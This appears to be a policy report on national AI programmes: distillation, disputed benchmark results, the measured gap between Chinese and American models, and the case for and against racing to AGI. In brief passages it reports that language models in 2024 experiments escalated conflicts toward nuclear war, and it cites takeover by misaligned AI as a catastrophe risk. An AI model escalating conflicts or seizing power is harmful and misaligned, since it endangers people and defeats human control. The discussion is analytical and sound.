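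V4-Flash is the best sign of how quickly the computing needed to train a capable model is falling. By the rule, training it took about a quarter fewer operations than training V3, yet in DeepSeek's own tests its base model beat that of V3.2, a later version of V3, on most benchmarks.

### Learning from another model

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The simplest way is to collect the teacher's answers and train the student to reproduce them. A developer with access to the teacher's internals can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token, which give the student far more information than the finished text.

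To make DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics, programming and agent work. The final model then wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each token towards those of the specialists. Because the final model is trained on its own answers, it can learn to correct the mistakes it makes.

Distillation saves the student model much of the trial and error that the teacher model needed. But the student can copy the teacher's mistakes, and it rarely becomes much better than the teacher at what it copies. Someone also has to pay for a good teacher first.

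Reinforcement learning needs no teacher if a computer can check the answers. The model tries the same mathematics problem several times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. This works well for mathematics and programming but is harder to apply to tasks such as writing a diplomatic letter, where there is no correct answer to check against.

Both methods can start from an existing open-weight model, so a small team can skip the main training on text and the large amount of computation it takes. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, so by the rule the 32-billion-parameter version took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3.

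### K2 Think

MBZUAI's first K2 Think model started from that version of Qwen2.5. *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes the three stages of building it.

K2 Think's developers first trained the model on a public collection of worked solutions that another model had written, which is a form of distillation. They then used reinforcement learning on nearly 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six fields, including mathematics, programming and science. Finally, they added support from other models. A second model wrote a plan for each question, K2 Think produced three answers, and an independent model compared them and chose the best.

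Most of the improvement from training seems to have come from the worked solutions. Reinforcement learning added only about 5 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. When the team applied it directly to Qwen2.5, without the worked solutions, it added nearly 40 per cent, but the resulting model was still much worse than the one trained on the solutions first.

MBZUAI and G42 (2025) announced that K2 Think outperformed leading reasoning models "20X larger". The team's own scores support this only for mathematics.

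| Model | Parameters | Four mathematics tests | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Think with outside help | 32 billion | 68.0 | 64.0 | 71.1 |
| K2 Think alone | 32 billion | 63.6 | — | — |
| Nvidia's Nemotron | 32 billion | 65.8 | 57.8 | 75.0 |
| OpenAI's GPT-OSS | 120 billion | 67.2 | 74.5 | 77.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 billion | 64.4 | 66.6 | 79.5 |
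| OpenAI's GPT-5 | Not public | 80.2 | 82.7 | 86.0 |

The score of 63.6 combines the separate scores that Cheng and colleagues report for the model without planning or selecting from three answers. On that basis, K2 Think scores below all three open-weight rivals in the table, including Nvidia's model of the same size.

Researchers at ETH Zurich soon disputed the results. They found that about half of the 173 questions in the hardest mathematics test also appeared in K2 Think's training data. That test supplies two-thirds of the questions behind the combined score. They also objected that K2 Think's results relied on other models while its rivals' results did not, and that the team had run GPT-OSS below its highest reasoning setting.

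The objection about training data is the most damaging, because a model's score on questions it has practised shows little about how it would do on new ones. Qwen2.5 has a similar weakness. Other researchers found that its training text probably included questions from popular mathematics tests, and that its scores could rise even when they rewarded it for wrong answers. This weakness cannot fully explain K2 Think's results, since K2 Think alone scored 77.7 per cent on the 2025 AIME, which took place after Alibaba released Qwen2.5. K2 Think was probably a good small mathematics model that its makers oversold.

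K2 Think also needed more computation than its size suggests. On the 2025 AIME, it wrote three answers per question, each about 24,000 tokens long, while DeepSeek V3.1 wrote one answer of about 15,000 tokens with 37 billion active parameters. By the two-operations rule, K2 Think did about four times as much work per question as DeepSeek V3.1, a model 20 times its size, even without counting the helpers. Its advantage was that it needed less memory, so it could run on a much smaller machine.

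### The successors to K2 Think

MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) replaced the Chinese base model with the university's own K2-V2. The team trained the 70-billion-parameter model with about 200 steps of reinforcement learning on answers of up to 32,000 tokens, then 50 steps on answers of up to 64,000. They also removed training questions that overlapped with the main tests, which deals with the most serious criticism of the first version.

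Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark index, tested the model independently and scored it four points above K2-V2. One of its tests measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should admit that it does not know, and this rate fell from 89 to 52 per cent. MBZUAI calls the model "fully sovereign". This is slightly generous, because some of the science questions came from an Nvidia dataset, but the UAE no longer needs Alibaba for the base model.

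With its newest family, K2 Horizon, MBZUAI has stopped trying to compete with a small model. The largest version has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and scored 47 on the index, 30 points more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). Four of the six models in the family share the same 22 trillion tokens of training text. If the largest is one of them, its main training took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations, a little less than DeepSeek-V3's. The team also produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic training text. It has published the programs that made this text, which other developers rarely do.

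### The allegations against Chinese laboratories

American laboratories distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but object when competitors distil them without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which it does not sell in China.

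| Company | Exchanges alleged | Abilities it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming and use of software tools |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Agents, programming, data analysis, vision |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies |

According to Anthropic, the companies bought access from resellers that ran large networks of accounts, one of which had more than 20,000 accounts at once. DeepSeek used its accounts to ask Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers step by step, which would make good training material. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

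Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check the underlying records, and Anthropic has an interest in the accusation because it competes with these companies and supports export controls. But Chan reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar campaigns.

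In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions within hours.

*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports several replies to the claims. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that his company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, because Fable became public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July. Other critics said that officials had not justified the claim of theft and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

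Xian is right that Moonshot could not have trained all of K3 on Fable's answers in that time. But he leaves out the period before 12 June, when Fable was available until the US government suspended it. Moonshot could have collected answers then and used them in the last stage of training, which can be short. The copyright argument reasonably answers the charge of theft, but a company can break a supplier's terms of service without infringing copyright.

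Science and Technology Daily argued that K3's performance was too good to have come from distillation, and pointed to the new designs in Moonshot's technical report. It cited the American researcher Nathan Lambert, who had visited Moonshot and thinks Chinese companies are as good at building models as American ones. The designs are strong evidence of original engineering, but they do not show where the company got the examples for its final training, because a model with a new design can still be trained on another model's answers.

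### How much distillation could explain

The alleged volume is tiny compared with a model's main training. Even if each of the 16 million exchanges contained 10,000 tokens, a generous assumption, they would total 160 billion tokens, about half a per cent of the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. DeepSeek's own share would be 1.5 billion tokens. Such amounts cannot have supplied most of a model's general knowledge, and they don't explain better use of chips or attention mechanisms that need less computation.

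In the final stages of training, a small amount of good data can have a large effect. K2 Think's reinforcement learning used fewer than 92,000 problems, so even the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek could be useful. The alleged campaigns also concentrated on programming, agents and reasoning, where worked examples help most.

Anthropic believes that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on American models. Brookings calls distillation "only a partial factor". The two descriptions are compatible, but neither includes a measurement. To measure the effect, a company would have to train the same model with and without answers from American models and publish both results. Until someone does, the safest conclusion is that distillation may have saved Chinese firms months of work on particular skills but does not account for most of what their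 models can do.

Distillation also matters for poorer programmes, because they can do it legally. DeepSeek, for example, releases models under an MIT licence that lets others train on their outputs. A national laboratory with a modest budget can therefore use a strong open-weight model as a teacher.

### Whether efficiency makes up for a shortage of chips

A laboratory with many chips can use the same clever engineering as one with few. This is the main problem with the view, which some people took DeepSeek's success to prove, that such engineering can cancel an advantage in chips. If one laboratory has ten times as many chips as another, and both adopt a method that makes training three times as efficient, each can do what used to take three times its chips, and the ratio between them is still ten to one.

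Methods spread quickly. Chan reports that Zhipu adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, and that American laboratories and chipmakers are working together on 4-bit formats. Sberbank used a design much like DeepSeek-V3's. Chinese laboratories publish many of their best ideas, which attracts users and recruits but also lets competitors copy those ideas.

Finding new methods also takes chips. DeepSeek left the cost of its earlier experiments out of the $5.58 million. A laboratory with more chips can test more ideas at once and try them on larger models. The shortage of chips may still have made Chinese researchers look harder for savings, as Chan suggests. A laboratory that finds a method first has an advantage until others copy it.

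Efficiency helps a government more if it wants a fixed level of ability than if it is trying to match the leading models, which keep improving. The computing for a good model for tax offices or schools gets cheaper every year.

The other reason chips remain important is that models need them to run. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token and running takes two, so running a model has used as much computation as its main training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. For V4-Pro, that is 99 trillion tokens. A popular service that handled a trillion tokens a day would reach that total in about 14 weeks and would still need the same computation each day after that.

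Reasoning models increase the demand for chips because they write thousands of tokens before they answer, and reinforcement learning adds more because the model must attempt each problem many times. Sparse attention and low precision let each chip serve more people, but the resulting lower prices attract more customers. A laboratory with few chips has to choose between serving those customers and training its next model.

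## How close national models come to the leading ones

Chinese laboratories are only months behind American ones on most tests, despite having far fewer chips. Other countries' models are further behind, and some have no recent score that allows a fair comparison.

### Scores by country

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is convenient because one company runs the same tests on models from many countries. But the company changed the tests several times in 2026, so scores in the table are comparable only within a column. A dash means no score was available for that version of the index.

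| Country or region | Version 4.1.1, August to early September 2026 | Version 5, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Claude Opus, 63 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 |
| China | Kimi K3, about 60 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 |
| South Korea | Motif 3, 47 | — |
| Europe | — | Mistral Large 4, 26 |
| United Arab Emirates | K2 Horizon, 47 (version uncertain) | — |
| Japan | — | — |
| India | — | — |

The figure of 60 for China is an estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open-weight model, probably Kimi K3, three points behind the leader on 1 September. In mid-November, Schock's *Qwen4-Max* (2026) gave a range of 60 to 65 for the leading Western models, with Fable 5.2 at the top. Mistral's score comes from AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's model gallery (2026), as of 2 November.

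A missing score does not mean a model did badly, because on that date only 15 of the 87 gallery models with an Artificial Analysis page had a version 5 total. K2 Horizon's score of 47 is almost certainly from an older version, because a 47 on version 5 would have put it above every Chinese model.

The best Korean model has no version 5 score either. East Money, citing the Korean trade paper The Elec, reports that on 2 December Korean models were up to 58 points behind foreign leaders. The weakest would therefore score 7 if the gap is measured from Fable 5.2's 65. The comparison covered companies supplying South Korea's free public chatbot, which the government had said would reach 90 per cent of the performance of paid foreign services.

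China's second entry, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, scored 43 on the index, three points below Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). It scored nine points higher than its predecessor with a quarter fewer active parameters. Alibaba had announced that the model beat both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 in coding tests (EconoTimes, *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests*, 2026). Both results may be correct, since coding makes up only a quarter of the index.

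A total can also hide large differences between subjects. Mistral Large 4 scored about 41 for office work but only 13 for science.

### Points and months

Analysts state a gap in two ways. A gap in points is the leader's score minus the follower's on the same day. A gap in months is the time since a frontier model first reached the score that the follower has now. The speed of the frontier connects them:

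gap in points ≈ points the frontier gains per month × gap in months

Suppose the leading models gain 2 points a month and a national laboratory is six months behind, so the gap is 12 points. If the leading models start gaining 5 points a month and the laboratory cuts its delay to four months, the gap grows to 20 points. The laboratory is then fewer months behind, but its customers can find a much better model elsewhere.

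Something similar may have happened this autumn. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale by estimating both the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level first reached by any model 93 days earlier, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323, first reached 177 days earlier.

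These figures imply that the frontier rose by roughly 14 points from June to September and 31 from September to December. If a laboratory had stayed three months behind throughout, its gap in points would have roughly doubled.

The gap in months also grows by a day for every day without a new release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind.

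Most published estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. For now the two comparisons are almost the same, because China's highest-scoring model is open-weight and the leading American models are closed.

### Estimates from two months to eight

Estimates of the delay vary by a factor of almost four. The lowest comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page by yaroslavvb that tracks 324 open models on the Artificial Analysis index. The highest comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Epoch AI has its own Epoch Capabilities Index and a separate version for hacking skills, which Barry describes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

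| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, one index | 2.2 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, one index | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | Best open-weight models, one index | 4 months |
| Barry | Late 2026 | Best open-weight model at hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks | About 8 months |

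DeepSeek V4 Pro has both the shortest and the longest delay, so the choice of tests must explain most of the difference. CAISI's tests covered hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of its nine benchmarks, including a software test that CAISI built itself, used questions that developers could not have seen.

CAISI is part of the US government, one of the competitors, and outsiders cannot check its private test. But independent researchers have found the same pattern. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 8 to 10 months on private ones and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder.

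Single releases can change these estimates a great deal. yaroslavvb estimated that DeepSeek's V3 was almost ten months behind in December 2024, while Raschka estimated that DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind a month later. Trend lines drawn through such jumps are unreliable. In June, Dborin (2026) extended one in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* until the delay reached zero on the date in the title. He doubted the result because the delay had stayed just under five months across 18 separate benchmarks. Raschka measured the delay on the projected date and found that it was 93 days.

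### Training towards the test

A model's test score can rise without the model becoming more useful. Test questions may get into the training data by accident, as seems to have happened with K2 Think, or the developer may choose training material that resembles the test. Keeping the questions private prevents accidental leaks and makes it harder to match training material to the test.

When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its index on 27 October, 60 per cent of the index came from tests with private questions or answers. The gap between the best closed model and Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 3 points to 12. On a set of scientific research tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent.

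Training towards the test probably explains only part of this change. The new tests are also harder, so they separate models that had all done well on the easier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro still came first on one of the nine tests, which measures how well models work in a computer's command line.

A private test may also show a gap between companies more than between countries. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page includes 60 tasks that test an engineer's judgement, for example in choosing a design or spotting a hidden risk. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6 per cent, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 16.7 per cent, and Meta's Muse Wonder and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 16.1 per cent. Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead of everyone else, including other American laboratories.

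The opposite mistake is to generalise from a test on which a Chinese model wins. In July, Kimi K3 beat the best American models in a ranking based on developers' votes on website code, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) made that generalisation in its title. Kimi K3 then did much worse than American models at exploiting software flaws. That result is also uncertain, because CAISI estimated K3's hacking skills from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

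Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, finds that open-weight models are very far behind on a few unfamiliar kinds of test and surprisingly strong on many others. He also finds them less robust in use, for example in long sessions. If he is right, any single number for the gap will mislead some readers.

### One model, several scores

Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the Artificial Analysis index on 9 June and 60 on 16 June, after the index changed version. By September its score was 50, according to an announcement in the archive of the newsletter The Code, although the model had not got worse. Comparing its June score with a Korean or Emirati model's score from September would therefore overstate the gap between them.

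This matters for governments that write an index into a target, as South Korea did with its 95 per cent rule. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 points on version 4.3.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page. That was three points behind the leader, or about 95 per cent of the leader's score. On version 5 the figure was 79 per cent, so the model would have gone from meeting the Korean target to missing it badly within a week.

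Artificial Analysis also revised its index in early September, shortly after South Korea's ministry had used it to judge the contest that eliminated Motif. Its co-founder George Cameron said the revision was unrelated to that decision, according to Jang (2026) in ZDNet Korea. Tests need replacing as models master them, so SemiAnalysis divides the history of the gap into eras, each with its own benchmarks.

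The effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons, can matter more than the version. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on version 5 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task.

Another problem is that the index consists mainly of English tests, while many national models are meant for other languages. Seo (2026) reports in iNews24 that Seoul National University tested models on 9,396 questions in Korean. Foreign models came first in all seven areas, leading by 3.7 percentage points in basic science and 23.6 in common sense and context. The Korean models were mostly a generation old, while the foreign ones included GPT-5.5, so the test exaggerates the gap. Even so, being designed for Korean did not make up for being older. Gemma 4, a small open-weight model from Google that any Korean company can download, came first in following instructions.

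### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these comparisons cover released models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic, for example, initially gave only selected users access to its Mythos model.

The measured delay equals the true one only if American and Chinese laboratories wait equally long before releasing their models. American laboratories probably wait longer, because their lead allows it and because some give the government early access for tests. The true American lead would then be longer than the measured one. But Chinese laboratories also hold models back, and nobody has published a comparison of waiting times. The true lead therefore can't be calculated from the index. This hardly matters to a company choosing a supplier, but the true lead may be the most important number for a defence ministry.

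### Adoption

Chinese models do much better by use than by score. Mozilla looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many competing models. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter by volume of text were open-weight, and Chinese developers built seven of those. DeepSeek also overtook Google in number of requests on the service, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

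OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch between models and compare prices. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and that traffic does not appear in OpenRouter's figures.

Downloads and derivative models, which other developers adapt from published ones, are older evidence for the same change. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found in late 2025 that Chinese models accounted for about 17 per cent of the site's downloads over the previous year and American ones for just under 16 per cent. Stanford researchers found that 63 per cent of the new derivatives in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. Download counts are a rough guide, because an automated system may fetch the same file many times and a company may download a model once and use it for years.

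In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79 per cent used open models, 71 per cent used closed ones, and half used both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach finished products. Developers complained most about the cost of computing, security and maintenance, and only 17 per cent complained about performance. This suggests that a country that wants its companies to use open models would gain more from good hosting and technical support than from a few extra points on an index.

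American companies are still far ahead in revenue. Many people use Chinese models because they are free or cheap. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert expects open models to spread in repetitive automated work. He also argues that only real revenue brings in further investment, which would favour the closed laboratories in the long run.

### What the money buys

The four largest American technology companies plan to invest about nine times as much this year as China's cloud companies, but American models lead Chinese ones by three to eight months. The lead is small for that much money partly because most of the American investment goes to serving customers, and because Chinese laboratories can learn from others' methods and models.

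The link between spending and model performance is weaker still among companies. Amazon is one of the four big American investors, yet its open-weight model is almost three months behind that of Moonshot, a start-up. Alphabet can spend more than Anthropic, but in October its best model scored 50 points on version 5 and Anthropic's scored 58. Motif also leads two larger companies, LG and SK Telecom, on the index.

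Chinese models are not reliably cheaper to run than American ones. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, on seven benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 cost less on five of them, but the results ranged from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more.

Money still seems necessary to get close to the frontier. The inexpensive Motif 3 was 13 points behind Kimi K3 in late summer. On version 5 of the index, Artificial Analysis gave only 32 points to GLM-5.3, which had tied with Kimi K3 in September, so Motif 3 would probably score in the twenties or lower, near Mistral. No model from a low-budget programme has come within ten points of the leader on any version of the index in the table.

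Such programmes can improve their position without spending more if they are willing to start from another developer's weights. At the end of October, the best downloadable model scored 32. A week later Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 14 points higher and gave every laboratory with enough chips to run it a better starting point.

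## Whether a state gains by trying to be first

Developers can now download a model that is only about three months behind the best one. This suggests that being first is worth little to a state, because others soon have similar models. Supporters of racing reply that AGI would be different, because the first country to control it could use it to extend its lead over all the others.

### The argument for racing

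Two philosophers, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define racing as making decisions about AI mainly in order to reach AGI before anyone else. A state that races avoids rules that would slow its own laboratories and tries to slow its rivals. The case for doing so has four main premises:

1. AGI is near.
2. The first country to have it gains a lasting lead.
3. That lead turns into economic and military power.
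4. A rival's lead would be worse than the risks of haste.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival would be at stake. Altman and Amodei have both argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies getting AGI before authoritarian states do. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says the race "is already on", citing Chinese infrastructure plans worth about $250 billion after adjusting for China's lower prices. It also calls for controls like those on nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group could use superintelligence unchecked.

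The best-known proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its 2024 report recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would have signed long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and given their supplies top priority under defence rules.

Money is probably the least important thing such a programme could add. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or over $30 billion in today's money, which is about a twentieth of what four American technology firms plan to invest this year. A government could help more by speeding up power supplies, protecting laboratories from spies and giving AI companies priority for scarce parts.

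### Whether AGI is near

The heads of the laboratories expect AGI within a few years, but they also raise money on that expectation. An earlier CNAS article (2025) urged humility because no one knows whether AGI is possible. But even a one-in-five chance of AGI within ten years would be a good reason for a government to prepare, and the speed of progress this autumn makes such a chance hard to dismiss.

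But expecting AGI soon gives a country as much reason to secure its computers, retrain its workers and negotiate with its rivals as it does to race. A government that races also might not know whether it has won. Froman points out in *China, the United States, and the AI Race* that the moment when AI becomes AGI might not be obvious.

### Whether the lead would last

Supporters of racing think AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a large enough lead to dominate every other state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single advance would give a state such a lead. If AI improves through a series of levels, a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but probably not one at level 29.

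American models currently lead Chinese ones by three to eight months. Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, asks what a winner could do in six months that would put it in a completely different position. Rivals can also shorten the lead by distilling the leading model or stealing its weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only level 5 would keep out the most capable states. They put AI companies at level 2 or 3 and think reaching level 4 or 5 would take them much longer than a few months.

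The atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, until the Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested its own in 1949. The American monopoly did not prevent the Soviet blockade of West Berlin.

The best argument for trying to be first is that AI might improve itself. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal thirty months of progress at the old speed. Rivals would speed up too when they reached the same stage, but until then the leader would have far better AI than anyone else. A leader with several times as many chips as a rival could also run many more copies of its AI to do research, so a rival that stole the model could not keep pace.

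Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid improvement would make AI harder to control, so perhaps no government would hold the advantage. This is a good reason to fear the outcome, but the lead could still be large if people kept control. A lasting lead is therefore plausible mainly if AI research speeds up sharply. Even then, much of the advantage would come from having more chips, which the United States already has.

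### How AGI could become power

CNAS names five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China. The table lists them, with examples of how each could help, or fail to help, a state that gets AGI first.

| CNAS's mechanism | How the first state could gain | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth and production | AI does much of the work of offices and laboratories | New factories and power stations still take years |
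| Influence over information | People around the world rely on its models | Other governments block or replace them |
| New military capabilities | Better weapons, planning and hacking | The army is slow to buy and use them |
| Misalignment or loss of control | A rival's AI fails and weakens the rival | Its own AI fails first |
| Political effects | Rising incomes strengthen the government | Job losses cause unrest |

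The last two mechanisms could easily leave the first state weaker than before. The others depend on turning AGI's abilities into practical results. According to CNAS, AGI would have to do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, which might sometimes be impossible. For example, an AI that designs a better drone is of limited use to a country that cannot build the drone in large numbers.

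China might be better at that second step. Froman reports that China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, while American factories installed about 34,000. If AGI's main benefits came through manufacturing, China could gain more than the United States even if the United States developed AGI first.

CNAS also advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, advice that makes sense only if a country can recover from coming second.

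### Military advantages and the evidence for them

Some claims about AGI and war are sweeping. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects that AI more capable than humans will immediately and totally disrupt strategic thought. More specific claims concern swarms of autonomous drones, faster decisions, hacking, and finding an enemy's nuclear missiles and submarines.

No state is known to have used AGI in a war, so the evidence on whether it would give a military advantage comes from weaker systems and from history. The evidence for an advantage is strongest in hacking, given the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that cyberattacks have rarely had a large effect, even in wars between countries that are good at them, but their evidence predates such models. In drone warfare, the number of drones may matter as much as their intelligence.

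The evidence on faster decisions is less encouraging. In experiments in 2024, language models tended to escalate conflicts towards nuclear war. Newer models may behave differently, but a commander who relies on AI to decide faster has less time to notice its mistakes or to telephone the other side.

Being able to find nuclear submarines would be the greatest advantage of all, and perhaps the most dangerous, because it could make the leading state less safe. A country that feared losing its missiles in a surprise attack might keep them ready to launch at the first ambiguous warning, even if it was wrong about what its rival's AI could find.

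Military superiority also does not guarantee victory. The United States had much better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but did not achieve its aims in either country.

### Whether losing is worse than hurrying

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five kinds of catastrophe that advanced AI could cause. AI with the wrong goals might seize power, or people might use obedient AI to seize it. A state might start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI. Smaller disruptions might add up to a collapse, or people might gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they lost control. Research on making AI do what people intend would mainly prevent the first. Preventing the others also requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build.

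Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study and could use them as assistants, so slower development would slow safety research too. This is partly right, but if a race doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more capable one replaced it.

The two philosophers use game theory to compare the choices. Higher numbers in the table are better for the state making the choice, but only their order matters.

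| What happens | The case for racing | After adding the dangers of a race | After also doubting that the lead would be decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With the first set of numbers, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race, although both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With the last set, a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, so two states that trust each other can both hold back.

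But racing is never the worse choice in the last set of payoffs, because if the rival races, racing yields 1 and not racing yields 0. A government that did not know whether its rival was racing might race to be safe. The case against racing therefore needs another premise, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes the rival more likely to race. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

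The numbers also depend on what people fear most. Someone who fears a permanent world dictatorship above all will agree that letting a rival race alone is the worst outcome. Someone who thinks a race could lead to human extinction may rank "both race" as the worst, and would then hold back even if a rival was racing.

China's documents suggest that its government cares more about adoption than about reaching AGI first, so an American crash programme meant to win a race could instead start one. The United States misjudged a rival when it began the Manhattan Project out of fear of a German bomb, which Germany was nowhere near building. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argued that no real race had begun, since governments were investing little, researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were open-weight. Their argument is a little weaker now that the United States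 has briefly cut foreigners off from two models and China has drafted export controls on AI, but both governments still leave most of the spending to companies.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed that fear of sabotage could prevent a race. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state came close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project. They would begin with secret sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Each state would expect this and so would not try to gain a dominant lead.

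To make the threat safer, Hendrycks and his colleagues want states to explain in advance how they would escalate. They also want data centres to be far from cities and more open to outside checks.

Data centres are vulnerable, as Iran's attacks on Amazon's sites in the UAE showed, although Iran was not trying to stop an AGI project. But sabotage would become much harder if countries responded by building many smaller sites, as the UAE is reportedly considering.

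Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that sabotage under MAIM could only slow progress, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers pass today's frontier without very large data centres. If AI projects also became hard to hack, bombing would be the only threat left. A state might then misjudge what was happening inside a data centre and attack the wrong one. Such misjudgement is a more serious problem for MAIM than for nuclear deterrence, which threatens to punish a nuclear attack that everyone can see.

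Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence completely. It could gain time in an emergency, but they cannot tell whether deterrence or a race is more likely to lead to nuclear war. MAIM may be useful as a warning that rivals would not quietly accept defeat, but it is too unstable to rely on for long.

### The alternatives

A state can put adoption first and let others pay for the most expensive research. Krikke argues in Asia Times that technologies such as electricity mostly reward the countries that use them well, not those that invent them first. Good use of AI brings benefits even if AGI never arrives. However, an adopter may build its economy around AI that a foreign government can take away. Anthropic's customers lost access to two models overnight in June, whereas nobody could switch off electricity in every foreign country at once.

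Open-weight models reduce that risk at low cost. A country can follow a few months behind the leaders, keep a copy of each good model and train people to adapt it. This works only if someone keeps publishing models near the frontier. A company or government that thought it had AGI would have little reason to give it away, so the strategy might fail when the lead mattered most.

Middle powers could also pool their resources. The yearly programme budgets of South Korea, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and India add up to about $8 billion, or 1.2 per cent of what the four American firms plan to invest in 2026. That is enough for a good open model but probably not for the best one, whether the countries share a CERN-style laboratory or divide the work among themselves.

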